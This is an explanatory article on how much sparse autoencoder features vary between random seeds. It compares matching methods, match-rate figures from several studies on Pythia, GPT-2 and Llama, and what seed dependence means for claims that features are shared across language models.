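# How much sparse autoencoders vary between training runs, and what that means for matching features across language models

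## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how are features matched between two of them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. A good part stands for one thing, such as text in Arabic script. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers can use them to compare two models by training an SAE on each, pairing up the parts, and counting how many have a partner. If most do, the models seem to have learned the same things. But two SAEs trained on the same model from different random numbers also fail to pair up completely, so a missing partner can reflect a difference between the models or only a difference between the training runs.

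### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector, and the numbers themselves are called activations. Pythia-160M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, carries 768 numbers per token from layer to layer in its residual stream, a running total that every layer takes as input and adds to. Each layer also contains a block called an MLP, whose individual units are called neurons.

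The inputs that activate a neuron often have nothing in common, which makes it hard to interpret a model by examining those inputs one neuron at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like these are called polysemantic, and they make everything connected to them hard to interpret as well. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the connection between them stands for twenty-five pairs of meanings.

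The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Because the angles aren't exactly right angles, each active feature also registers faintly along the directions of the others. This interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because then few are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. A network kept only the two most important features when the features were dense, but stored more than two, in directions not all at right angles,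 when they were sparse.

If something like this happens in real models, each neuron is only one axis in a space that contains many feature directions, so the goal is to recover those directions.

### Inside the autoencoder

An SAE attempts the recovery by writing every activation vector $x$ as a sum:

$$x \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n$$

The directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the same for every token, but the amounts $z_i$ vary. The amounts are never negative, and on any one token nearly all of them are zero. The set of $n$ directions is called the SAE's dictionary, and $n$ is the dictionary size.

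Two steps produce the sum. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder computes the amounts and a decoder turns them back into an activation vector:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{pre}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_{enc}$ and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ belong to the same unit, called a latent. The row is the latent's encoder direction. Together with a bias, it determines when and how strongly the latent is active. The column is the latent's decoder direction $d_i$, which the latent adds to the reconstruction. A feature is the pattern in the model's activations that a latent supposedly represents. Paulo and Belrose (2026) distinguish between latents and features in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different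 Features*. The distinction is useful because two SAEs can share a feature, but each has its own latents.

Accurate reconstruction would not be enough to fix the dictionary. With more directions than dimensions, countless different sums give back the same vector. Sparsity is what narrows the choice, and the older way to get it is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

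The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also pulls the activation of every active latent towards zero. Suppose $x$, after subtracting the bias, is exactly 5 units of $d_1$, and only latent 1 is active. The loss is then $(5 - z_1)^2 + \lambda z_1$, which is smallest at $z_1 = 5 - \lambda/2$, below the correct value of 5.

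Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, popularised a different rule, TopK. The encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$$

The loss is now only the reconstruction error, so no sparsity penalty shrinks the activations. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it. Gao and colleagues also found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at equal sparsity. A ReLU latent is active whenever its score exceeds its own threshold, while a TopK latent's score must be among the $k$ highest, so the same score can make it active on one token but not on the next. There are also hybrids and related designs, such as JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent.

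Under an L1 penalty, an SAE could halve all its activations and double the length of its decoder directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The standard fix is to hold every decoder direction at length one. *Llama Scope* (2024), a large suite of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, keeps the same constraint with TopK and restores the unit length after each training batch. The constraint matters for comparisons because it leaves all the information about strength in the activations, so decoder directions can't differ in length.

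The researcher chooses the dictionary size before training, and there is no agreed right number. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. The effective size can be smaller than the chosen size because some latents die during training, meaning they never activate again. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and 7% die in their largest SAE with them. A dead latent still has a decoder direction, so any count over the whole dictionary includes it unless the researcher filters it out.

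The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. It determines the SAE's starting weights and, in some studies, the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights and gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Other studies varied both. In either case the model, layer and training recipe stay the same, and ideally the SAE would learn the same dictionary each time.

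### The universality claim

Researchers match features across models to test a claim that is older than SAEs. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features plus the weights that connect them. They admitted that their evidence was anecdotal. For example, curve detectors had been found in four different image networks.

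If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could catalogue features once, in something like a periodic table, and reuse it for the next model. If it mostly fails, Olah and colleagues thought, the field would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that they stop changing every year. Bricken and colleagues saw a second use for universality. An SAE will always output some dictionary, but a feature that recurs in a different model is less likely to be an artefact of the procedure, or would at least have to be a consistent one.

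The universality claim has several versions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, distinguish universality across training settings, across model sizes, across architectures, and across languages or kinds of data. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, defend a weaker version, which a pair of models can satisfy even if their SAEs learn different features, as long as the features in each SAE relate to each other in similar ways.

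### Why latents have to be matched at all

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 1 of one SAE does not generally correspond to latent 1 of another. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a shuffled copy. If the rows of a trained SAE's encoder are put in random order and the columns of its decoder are rearranged to match, the copy computes the same function and contains the same features, because the order of terms does not change a sum. But comparing the two latent by latent, in order, would suggest that they had almost nothing in common. A dictionary of $n$ latents has $n!$ such copies, and training from a new seed could produce any of them.

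So before comparing two SAEs one has to decide which latent goes with which, and for that one needs a measure of how alike two latents are. The most common is the decoder cosine, the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two feature directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If both directions have unit length, it is just their dot product. Computing it requires only the two weight matrices, without running the model on any text.

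The encoder cosine is the same quantity for encoder directions. It isn't redundant. Training often begins with the encoder as a mirror image (the transpose) of the decoder, but the two can drift apart, and then the direction a latent adds no longer tells you exactly when it is active. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, constructed the extreme case on purpose, using SAEs on image models. Li copied an SAE, left every decoder direction where it was, and moved the encoder directions around among the latents. Every latent in the copy has a decoder cosine of 1 with its original, and yet the pattern of activity behind it has changed. (Li's own preference is to compare latents by what happens to the network's output when one removes them.)

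### Nearest neighbours against one-to-one matching

There are two standard ways to pair latents using a table of cosines. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with the latent in the second that has the highest cosine with it, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent a different partner and chooses the assignment that maximises the total cosine over all pairs. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment efficiently, without searching all $n!$ possibilities.

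Matching can be done by hand when each SAE has only three latents. Let SAE B's decoder directions be the axes of a three-dimensional space, $b_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $b_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ and $b_3 = (0, 0, 1)$. Let SAE A's be $a_1 = (0.96, 0.28, 0)$, $a_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $a_3 = (0, 0.28, 0.96)$. All six vectors have length one, so the cosine between $a_i$ and $b_j$ is their dot product, which is the $j$th coordinate of $a_i$.

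| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest entry in each row, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ both match $b_1$, and $a_3$ matches $b_3$. Every latent of A has a match with a cosine of at least 0.8, but none of them match $b_2$.

One-to-one matching selects the assignment with the highest total cosine from six possibilities. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$ gives 0.96 + 0.60 + 0.96 = 2.52. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$, $a_2$ with $b_1$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$ gives 0.28 + 0.80 + 0.96 = 2.04. The other four totals are below 1.3. The first assignment is therefore selected, and it matches $a_2$ with $b_2$ at a cosine of 0.60, even though $a_2$ has a cosine of 0.80 with $b_1$.

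Suppose a pair counts as a match when its cosine is at least 0.7. The match rate, meaning the share of latents with a counterpart, is then three out of three by nearest neighbour from A to B, and two out of three one to one. The nearest-neighbour rate from B to A is also two out of three. Reading down the columns, $b_1$ matches $a_1$ and $b_3$ matches $a_3$, but the highest cosine for $b_2$ is 0.60. Neither method is wrong. The directions $a_1$ and $a_2$ are very close, with a cosine of 0.94, and A may well have split a feature that B represents with a single latent. If so, nearest-neighbour matching counts both parts of the split feature as matched, while one-to-one matching leaves one unmatched.

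The Hungarian algorithm maximises the total similarity across all pairs, rather than the number of good pairs. It will break up a pair with a cosine of 0.9 if the two leftover latents have a cosine of only 0.1 with each other and swapping partners gives two pairs at 0.6, because the total rises from 1.0 to 1.2. With a threshold of 0.7, the original pairing has one match and the new pairing has none.

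In practice, these differences have turned out small for SAEs of equal size on the same model. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of common features was essentially unchanged when they replaced the Hungarian algorithm with nearest-neighbour matching. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) switched from nearest-neighbour matching to the Hungarian algorithm, and 97.8% of the latents matched by either method were matched by both. These results can't be extended to dictionaries of unequal size. If one dictionary is twice as large as the other, one-to-one matching must leave half of its latents without a partner.

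### What counts as a match

The threshold of 0.7 is a convention. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much smaller than the angle between most random directions in 768 dimensions. Two such directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, and the best of 32,768 random candidates reaches only about 0.15. Learned directions aren't randomly distributed, so coincidental matches between them will have higher cosines than that. A better argument for a cut-off somewhere in the middle is that when Paulo and Belrose plotted the cosines of their matched pairs, the pairs fell into two groups, one of close counterparts and one of pairs with little in common. A threshold between the groups misclassifies fewer latents than one that cuts through a group.

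Studies that use the same cosine threshold of 0.7 may still apply different matching rules. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder directions. They call a feature shared only if both matchings pair its latent with the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of latents on which the encoder and decoder matchings agree and, separately, the smaller share that also clears a threshold on both cosines. Gerasimov and colleagues require only a nearest neighbour with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The stricter rule can only lower the match rate, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

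With more than two seeds one can go further and score each latent on its own. Gerasimov and colleagues take one SAE as an anchor, train $N$ others that differ only in their seeds, and count how many of these contain a counterpart for latent $i$:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos(d_i, d_j^{(k)}) \geq 0.7\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if SAE number $k$ has a direction close enough and 0 otherwise. The result is the latent's reappearance rate. They call a latent stable if this rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

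Other researchers drop the threshold and report an average. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. Despite the name, it is an average of cosines over the best one-to-one matching $\sigma$:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \cos(d_i, d'_{\sigma(i)}) \right|$$

In the three-latent example, the PW-MCC is 2.52 / 3 = 0.84. A score of 1 means that the two dictionaries are the same except possibly for the order, length and sign of their directions. Ignoring sign is debatable for SAEs because their activations are never negative, so a latent that adds $d$ can't replace one that adds $-d$. A larger problem is that very different sets of cosines can have the same average. A PW-MCC of 0.70 could mean that every pair has a cosine of exactly 0.70, which is a match rate of 100% under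 the usual threshold, or that 70% of pairs are identical and the other 30% are at right angles.

The alternative to comparing weights is to compare behaviour. Run the same text through both SAEs, write down each latent's activation on every token, and correlate the resulting lists. For a given latent, the best-match correlation is the highest value it reaches with any latent on the other side:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}(z_i, z'_j)$$

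Here $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are lists with one entry per token, and the correlation is Pearson's, which ignores differences of scale. Wang and colleagues call this the max pairwise Pearson correlation and compute it over a million tokens of web text. It is a nearest-neighbour measure, so several features can have the same match, and the result depends on which autoencoder one starts from. Adding candidate features can raise the maximum but not lower it.

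Correlation measures whether latents are active at the same time but not whether they add the same thing, which is the opposite limitation to that of the decoder cosine. Bricken and colleagues found two latents in different models with an activation correlation of 0.98. Both were active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, but their direct effects on the model's next-token scores were negatively correlated. This mattered little in that case, because both promoted the full stop that comes next and their effects differed among tokens that were implausible anyway. Olah and colleagues had warned of a more basic problem, that a detector for fur and a detector for the bodies of dogs would correlate strongly despite being different features.

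For two SAEs trained on the same model, it may not matter much whether latents are matched by their weights or by their behaviour. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matches latents across seeds by decoder cosine and, separately, by average activation on each of 50,000 images, and both give the same ranking of training methods. Matching by weights takes less compute, but it doesn't work across models.

### Two models, two coordinate systems

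A decoder direction is a list of coordinates, which only have meaning relative to a set of axes. Two SAEs on the same layer of the same model share those axes, but two different models generally do not. Elhage and colleagues illustrate why with word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent its input tokens. If the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, the model behaves identically but its embeddings have different coordinates. Nothing in training favors one version over the other.

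Suppose a second model is a copy of the first, except that a rotation $R$ turns every activation vector $x$ into $Rx$ and later weights turn it back. We can make an SAE for the second model from the first model's SAE by rotating the decoder directions and decoder bias by $R$ and multiplying the encoder matrix by $R^{-1}$ on the right. The new encoder undoes the rotation first, so each latent has the same activation as before, and the reconstruction error is also the same. Every best-match correlation between the two SAEs is therefore 1. But the cosine between the decoder directions $d_i$ and $Rd_i$ can take any value, depending on $R$. It is 0 if $R$ is a quarter turn in a plane containing $d_i$. Matching by decoder cosine could thus find no shared features in two functionally identical models.

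The cosine between features from different models is often undefined, because the models' activation vectors have different numbers of entries. Lan and colleagues, for example, compare Pythia-70M, whose vectors have 512 entries, with Pythia-160M, whose vectors have 768. A researcher could first fit a map from one model's space into the other's and then measure cosines, but the results would depend on how good the map is.

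Activation correlation avoids all this because it compares features' activations on the same tokens, but it requires both models to split text into tokens the same way. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model that uses the same tokenizer, and Lan and colleagues also compared only models that share a tokenizer. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement by stepping through the token sequences of several models in parallel until each has covered exactly the same stretch of text. They then take the activations at the last token of each stretch.

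The other solution is to use measures that rotation does not affect. Lan and colleagues first pair latents by activation correlation, then line up the two decoder matrices row by row and test whether the paired latents are arranged similarly. One of their measures, representational similarity analysis, computes the distances between all the decoder directions within each SAE, which rotation does not change, and then the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The other, singular value canonical correlation analysis, keeps the main directions of variation in each matrix and finds the linear combinations of them that correlate best between the two matrices. They compare both scores with those of randomly shuffled pairings.

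High scores on these measures show that well-paired latents are arranged alike, but not what share of all latents can be well paired. Lan and colleagues drop pairs whose strongest tokens are punctuation or spaces, as well as pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens. They note that filtering out punctuation and similar tokens raises the scores considerably. Random shuffling is also a weak baseline. Beating it means that the pairing carries some information, but doesn't show how high two SAEs on a single model would have scored.

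That last gap affects every method of comparing models through SAEs. Wang and colleagues describe the sources of difference as nested regions. The innermost is variation from training the SAE, including its initialisation, batch size, learning rate and data. The next region adds variation from training the language model, and the outermost adds differences in architecture. A comparison in an outer region also includes the variation from the regions inside it, because a second model needs a second SAE.

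In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs trained on two small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Many latents in each SAE closely matched one in the other, but some did not. The researchers wrote that the unmatched latents might reflect different "feature splittings" in the two SAEs or different "true features" in the two models. Both the models and the SAEs differed, and an unmatched latent looks the same in either case, so it is unclear which caused the mismatches.

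## How many features do two autoencoders share when only the random seed differs?

Published estimates of the proportion of shared features range from 30% to more than 90%. They differ partly because certain kinds of SAE depend on the seed much more than others. The rest of the variation comes from what researchers count as a match, how large they make the dictionary and how long they train it.

### Two seeds, then nine

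Paulo and Belrose report the lowest figures. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens from Pythia's training data. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features under the researchers' strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

A lower cut-off would have counted some of the remaining latents as shared. Pairs on which the two matchings agreed had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, so a number of them must have been just below the cut-off. But where the matchings chose different partners, the average was only 0.33, and latents in such poorly aligned pairs usually had unrelated meanings.

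The overlap was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Larger dictionaries overlapped less in these experiments, so the drop may be due to dictionary size rather than to Llama.

Comparing only two SAEs can't show whether an unmatched latent rarely reappears or just happened to be missing from the one other SAE. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and matched all 36 pairs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other SAE, independently of the rest, about 1.3% ($0.58^8$) would have no counterpart in any of the other eight. The actual share was about 35%. So latents must differ widely in how likely they are to reappear, and a large group of them almost never do.

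Thirty-five percent of 32,768 latents is about 11,500 per SAE. Across the nine SAEs, roughly 100,000 latents appeared in only one, about three times the size of a single dictionary. The share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that keeps falling. They conclude that some latents will never have a counterpart, at least with a small number of SAEs. Nine seeds is a short series for extrapolating a limit, but the decline is clearly slow.

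### Are the unmatched latents junk?

Paulo and Belrose used automated explanations to test whether the unmatched latents were all noise, in which case a researcher could discard them and compare the rest. They had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, write a short description of a latent from 40 examples of text that activated it. The same model then used the description to distinguish 100 texts that activated the latent from 100 that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The descriptions scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

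Latents found with more seeds scored higher on average, but many found in only one SAE also had good descriptions. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it. The match's description, about characters inside longer words, scored 0.56. Another latent, for definite articles and similar words in legal language, scored 0.91 and had a match at a cosine of 0.27. Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs because one latent scored high and the other low, so the examples show that such latents exist, but not how common they are.

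A clear meaning is no evidence that an unmatched feature is specific to one model. The Supreme Court latent has a clear meaning and a high score, yet it can appear in one SAE and be missing from another trained on the same model. A researcher who compared SAEs from two different models and found the latent in only one could easily report it as something only that model had learned.

### The recipe changes the answer

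The 42% overlap depends on how the SAEs were trained as well as on the model, Pythia-160M. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose raised $k$, the number of latents active on each token, and rose when they trained for longer. It was nearly constant across the model's middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. SAEs on MLP outputs overlapped more than SAEs on the residual stream in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model of about the same size, and in SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia.

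The overlap between seeds also depended on the activation function. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at equal sparsity. So did Gated SAEs, which also use an L1 penalty but compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

### Ninety-five chances to reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, using a billion tokens of web text. As in Paulo and Belrose's work, the SAEs differed only in their starting weights. If one SAE is the anchor, each of its latents can reappear in up to 95 others.

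The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. This number is comparable in kind with the 42%, because averaging the reappearance rates over the anchor's $n$ latents gives the same result as averaging the match rates over the $N$ other SAEs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the share of the anchor's latents that have a counterpart in SAE $k$. A typical pair of these SAEs therefore had a match rate of about 75%.

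Several differences could explain why that is so much higher than 42%. The rule is looser because it ignores the encoder, the dictionaries were half the size, and the model and the place in the model were different. Neither paper separates these causes, so we can't conclude that GPT-2's features are more reproducible than Pythia's.

The mean again combines latents that reappear at very different rates. In the main setting, 52.2% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs) and 9.8% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The remaining 38% fall between these two ends of the scale, and must reappear in about 60% of the other SAEs on average to give an overall mean of 0.75.

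Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE types on the same layer with the same dictionary size. Explained variance is the share of variation in the model's activations that the reconstruction captures, so higher is better.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
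| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

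In TopK autoencoders, a larger $k$ improves reconstruction but makes the features less reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose also saw on Pythia. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty have almost no unstable latents but the poorest reconstruction at comparable sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

Two SAEs can reconstruct a model's activations equally well and still differ a lot in the share of their latents that depends on the seed, so the trade-off doesn't fully explain the differences in stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents per token and the TopK SAE with 32 have similar explained variance, at 0.856 and 0.862, but 76.4% of the ReLU SAE's latents are stable, compared with 61.9% of the TopK SAE's. The ReLU SAE does, however, use nearly three times as many active latents per token. JumpReLU with 93 active latents reaches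 the same explained variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

Differences of several percentage points between rows may mean little, because a wider sweep in the same paper gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for what looks like the same TopK configuration. The ordering of the main SAE types is more reliable, since it held when Gerasimov and colleagues made the cosine threshold stricter or looser.

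The same sweep covers other layers and models. In GPT-2, 34% of latents were stable and 22% unstable at layer 4, compared with 48% and 3% at layer 10, near the end of the model. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, 68% were stable and 0.5% unstable at layer 18. Pythia-160M showed no such clear trend with depth. The low stability in GPT-2's early layers is consistent with the lower overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in early layers. If two models appear to share fewer features in early layers than in late ones, variation between SAE training runs alone could explain the difference.

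### The earlier and more reassuring results

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2's residual stream and found that different seeds led to similar features. Paulo and Belrose put the share of common latents above 90% both in that work and in a GPT-2 study by Patrick Leask and colleagues. Their own figures are much lower, which they say could be because the earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK.

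Dictionary size can't explain the result from Braun and colleagues. Their dictionaries had 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 were still alive after training in the layer they examined most closely, which is close to the 32,768 latents in the Pythia SAEs that shared 42% of their latents. The activation function is a more likely explanation, because ReLU SAEs were far more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs in the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues.

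SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty don't always learn similar features across seeds, however. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs end to end. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the model as usual, and trained the SAE to keep the model's final predictions close to the originals, with the usual L1 penalty but no requirement to reproduce the layer's own activations. These SAEs learned quite different features from one seed to the next. When Braun and colleagues also required the activations in later layers to stay close to the originals, the features were again similar across seeds. Apparently many different sets of features can preserve a model's predictions, but far fewer can also preserve its later activations.

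### A similarity of 0.80 and a match rate of 42%

A later result seems to contradict both the low figures and the ranking of SAE types. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained seven types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens and three seeds per type. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent, with a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK, and standard ReLU SAEs were less consistent. They take this as evidence that high consistency is achievable and that Paulo and Belrose were too pessimistic.

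The reported numbers disagree mostly because some are average cosines and others are match rates. If half the pairs have a cosine of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, the mean is 0.80, but only 50% pass a threshold of 0.7. A mean of 0.80 is compatible with any match rate from about a third upwards. In the lowest case, a third of the pairs are identical and the rest are just under 0.7, since $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.7 = 0.8$.

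In Song and colleagues' comparison of two TopK SAEs, 2,743 of 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine below 0.58. At least 17% therefore fail the usual threshold, so the decoder-only match rate is at most 83%. Since the mean cosine was 0.80, the rate also can't be much below half. This range is consistent with the 75% on GPT-2. It doesn't conflict with the 42% either, because that figure came from a dictionary twice as large and a rule that also tests the encoder.

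The pairs with low cosines do seem to be mismatches. Song and colleagues generated a description for each latent and had a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions in each pair from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.7 for the group with the lowest cosines. Each average is based on only 20 pairs, but the differences between groups are large.

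Tuning also helps to explain the 0.80. For every SAE type, Song and colleagues tried a range of settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The 0.80 is therefore what a TopK SAE can reach when tuned for consistency, while researchers who publish SAEs usually tune them for reconstruction and sparsity. Song and colleagues report that consistency falls when $k$, one of the relevant settings, is too large or too small.

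The disagreement over ReLU is harder to resolve. Song and colleagues' standard ReLU SAEs had many latents that were hardly ever active, while their TopK SAEs had few. These latents matched badly and lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that brings dead latents back into use. This may have prevented the problem in their ReLU SAEs, which would explain why the two rankings differ, but this is a guess. Experiments by Paulo and Belrose, Braun and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty can be very reproducible, while those by Song and colleagues suggest that a well-tuned TopK SAE does better.

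### Rare latents match worst

Latents that are active more often tend to match better across seeds. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs of their TopK SAEs by how often they were active. The 127 rarest pairs, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51. The largest group, active between 54 and about 1,200 times per million, averaged 0.84, and the 33 most active pairs averaged 0.96. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%.

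Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent relationship between how often a latent fires and whether other SAEs find it. The most active latents had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the least active had none. But quite a few unmatched latents were more active than the typical latent that every SAE found. Low frequency is therefore a useful warning that a latent may depend on the seed, but discarding every rare latent would remove some reproducible ones and keep some that depend on the seed.

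A match rate counts each latent once, no matter how rarely it activates. An SAE with thousands of rare latents can have a low match rate even if most of the latents active on an ordinary sentence have counterparts in the other SAE. Two cross-model studies could therefore give quite different results for the same pair of models if one reports the share of matched latents and the other weights latents by their activity.

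### Good reconstruction comes first

The SAEs discussed so far were trained on at least 400 million tokens. SAEs trained on fewer tokens can reconstruct activations well but share very few features across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length in their main TopK setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept growing at a slowing rate. The main runs used a billion tokens and had 9.8% unstable latents, so training ten times longer removed only about two percentage points. Too little training is evidently not the only cause of seed dependence in TopK SAEs.

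Stopping too soon does make it far worse, however, and the loss curve gives no warning. To see this, one has to know what score to expect from dictionaries that have nothing in common. A frequent measure is the mean maximum cosine similarity, which takes each latent's nearest neighbour in the other SAE and averages the cosines. Even random dictionaries score above zero on it, since in $d$ dimensions the best of $n$ random directions has a cosine of very roughly

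$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

so the score to beat rises with the dictionary size and falls with the dimension.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every similarity score with that of random dictionaries. With limited compute and a stored set of activations, the reconstruction loss could look converged while the similarity between decoders stayed within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the decoders more similar. Agreement in when the latents were active and how they affected the model appeared later.

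Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* shows that reconstruction can stop improving long before decoders trained from different seeds become similar. The main test case was a small transformer with 128 dimensions that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the decoders were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then climbed for more than 1,000 epochs and settled at 0.73. That was 2.44 times the random level, which implies a random level of about 0.30.

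On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, sufficiently trained SAEs of several sizes all reached between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random level. These multiples are higher than the arithmetic model's, but the random level is also much lower in 1,024 dimensions, at about 0.1, so the similarity itself would be around 0.4 to 0.6. Multiples of the random level can show that two dictionaries have something in common, but they are a poor way to compare models.

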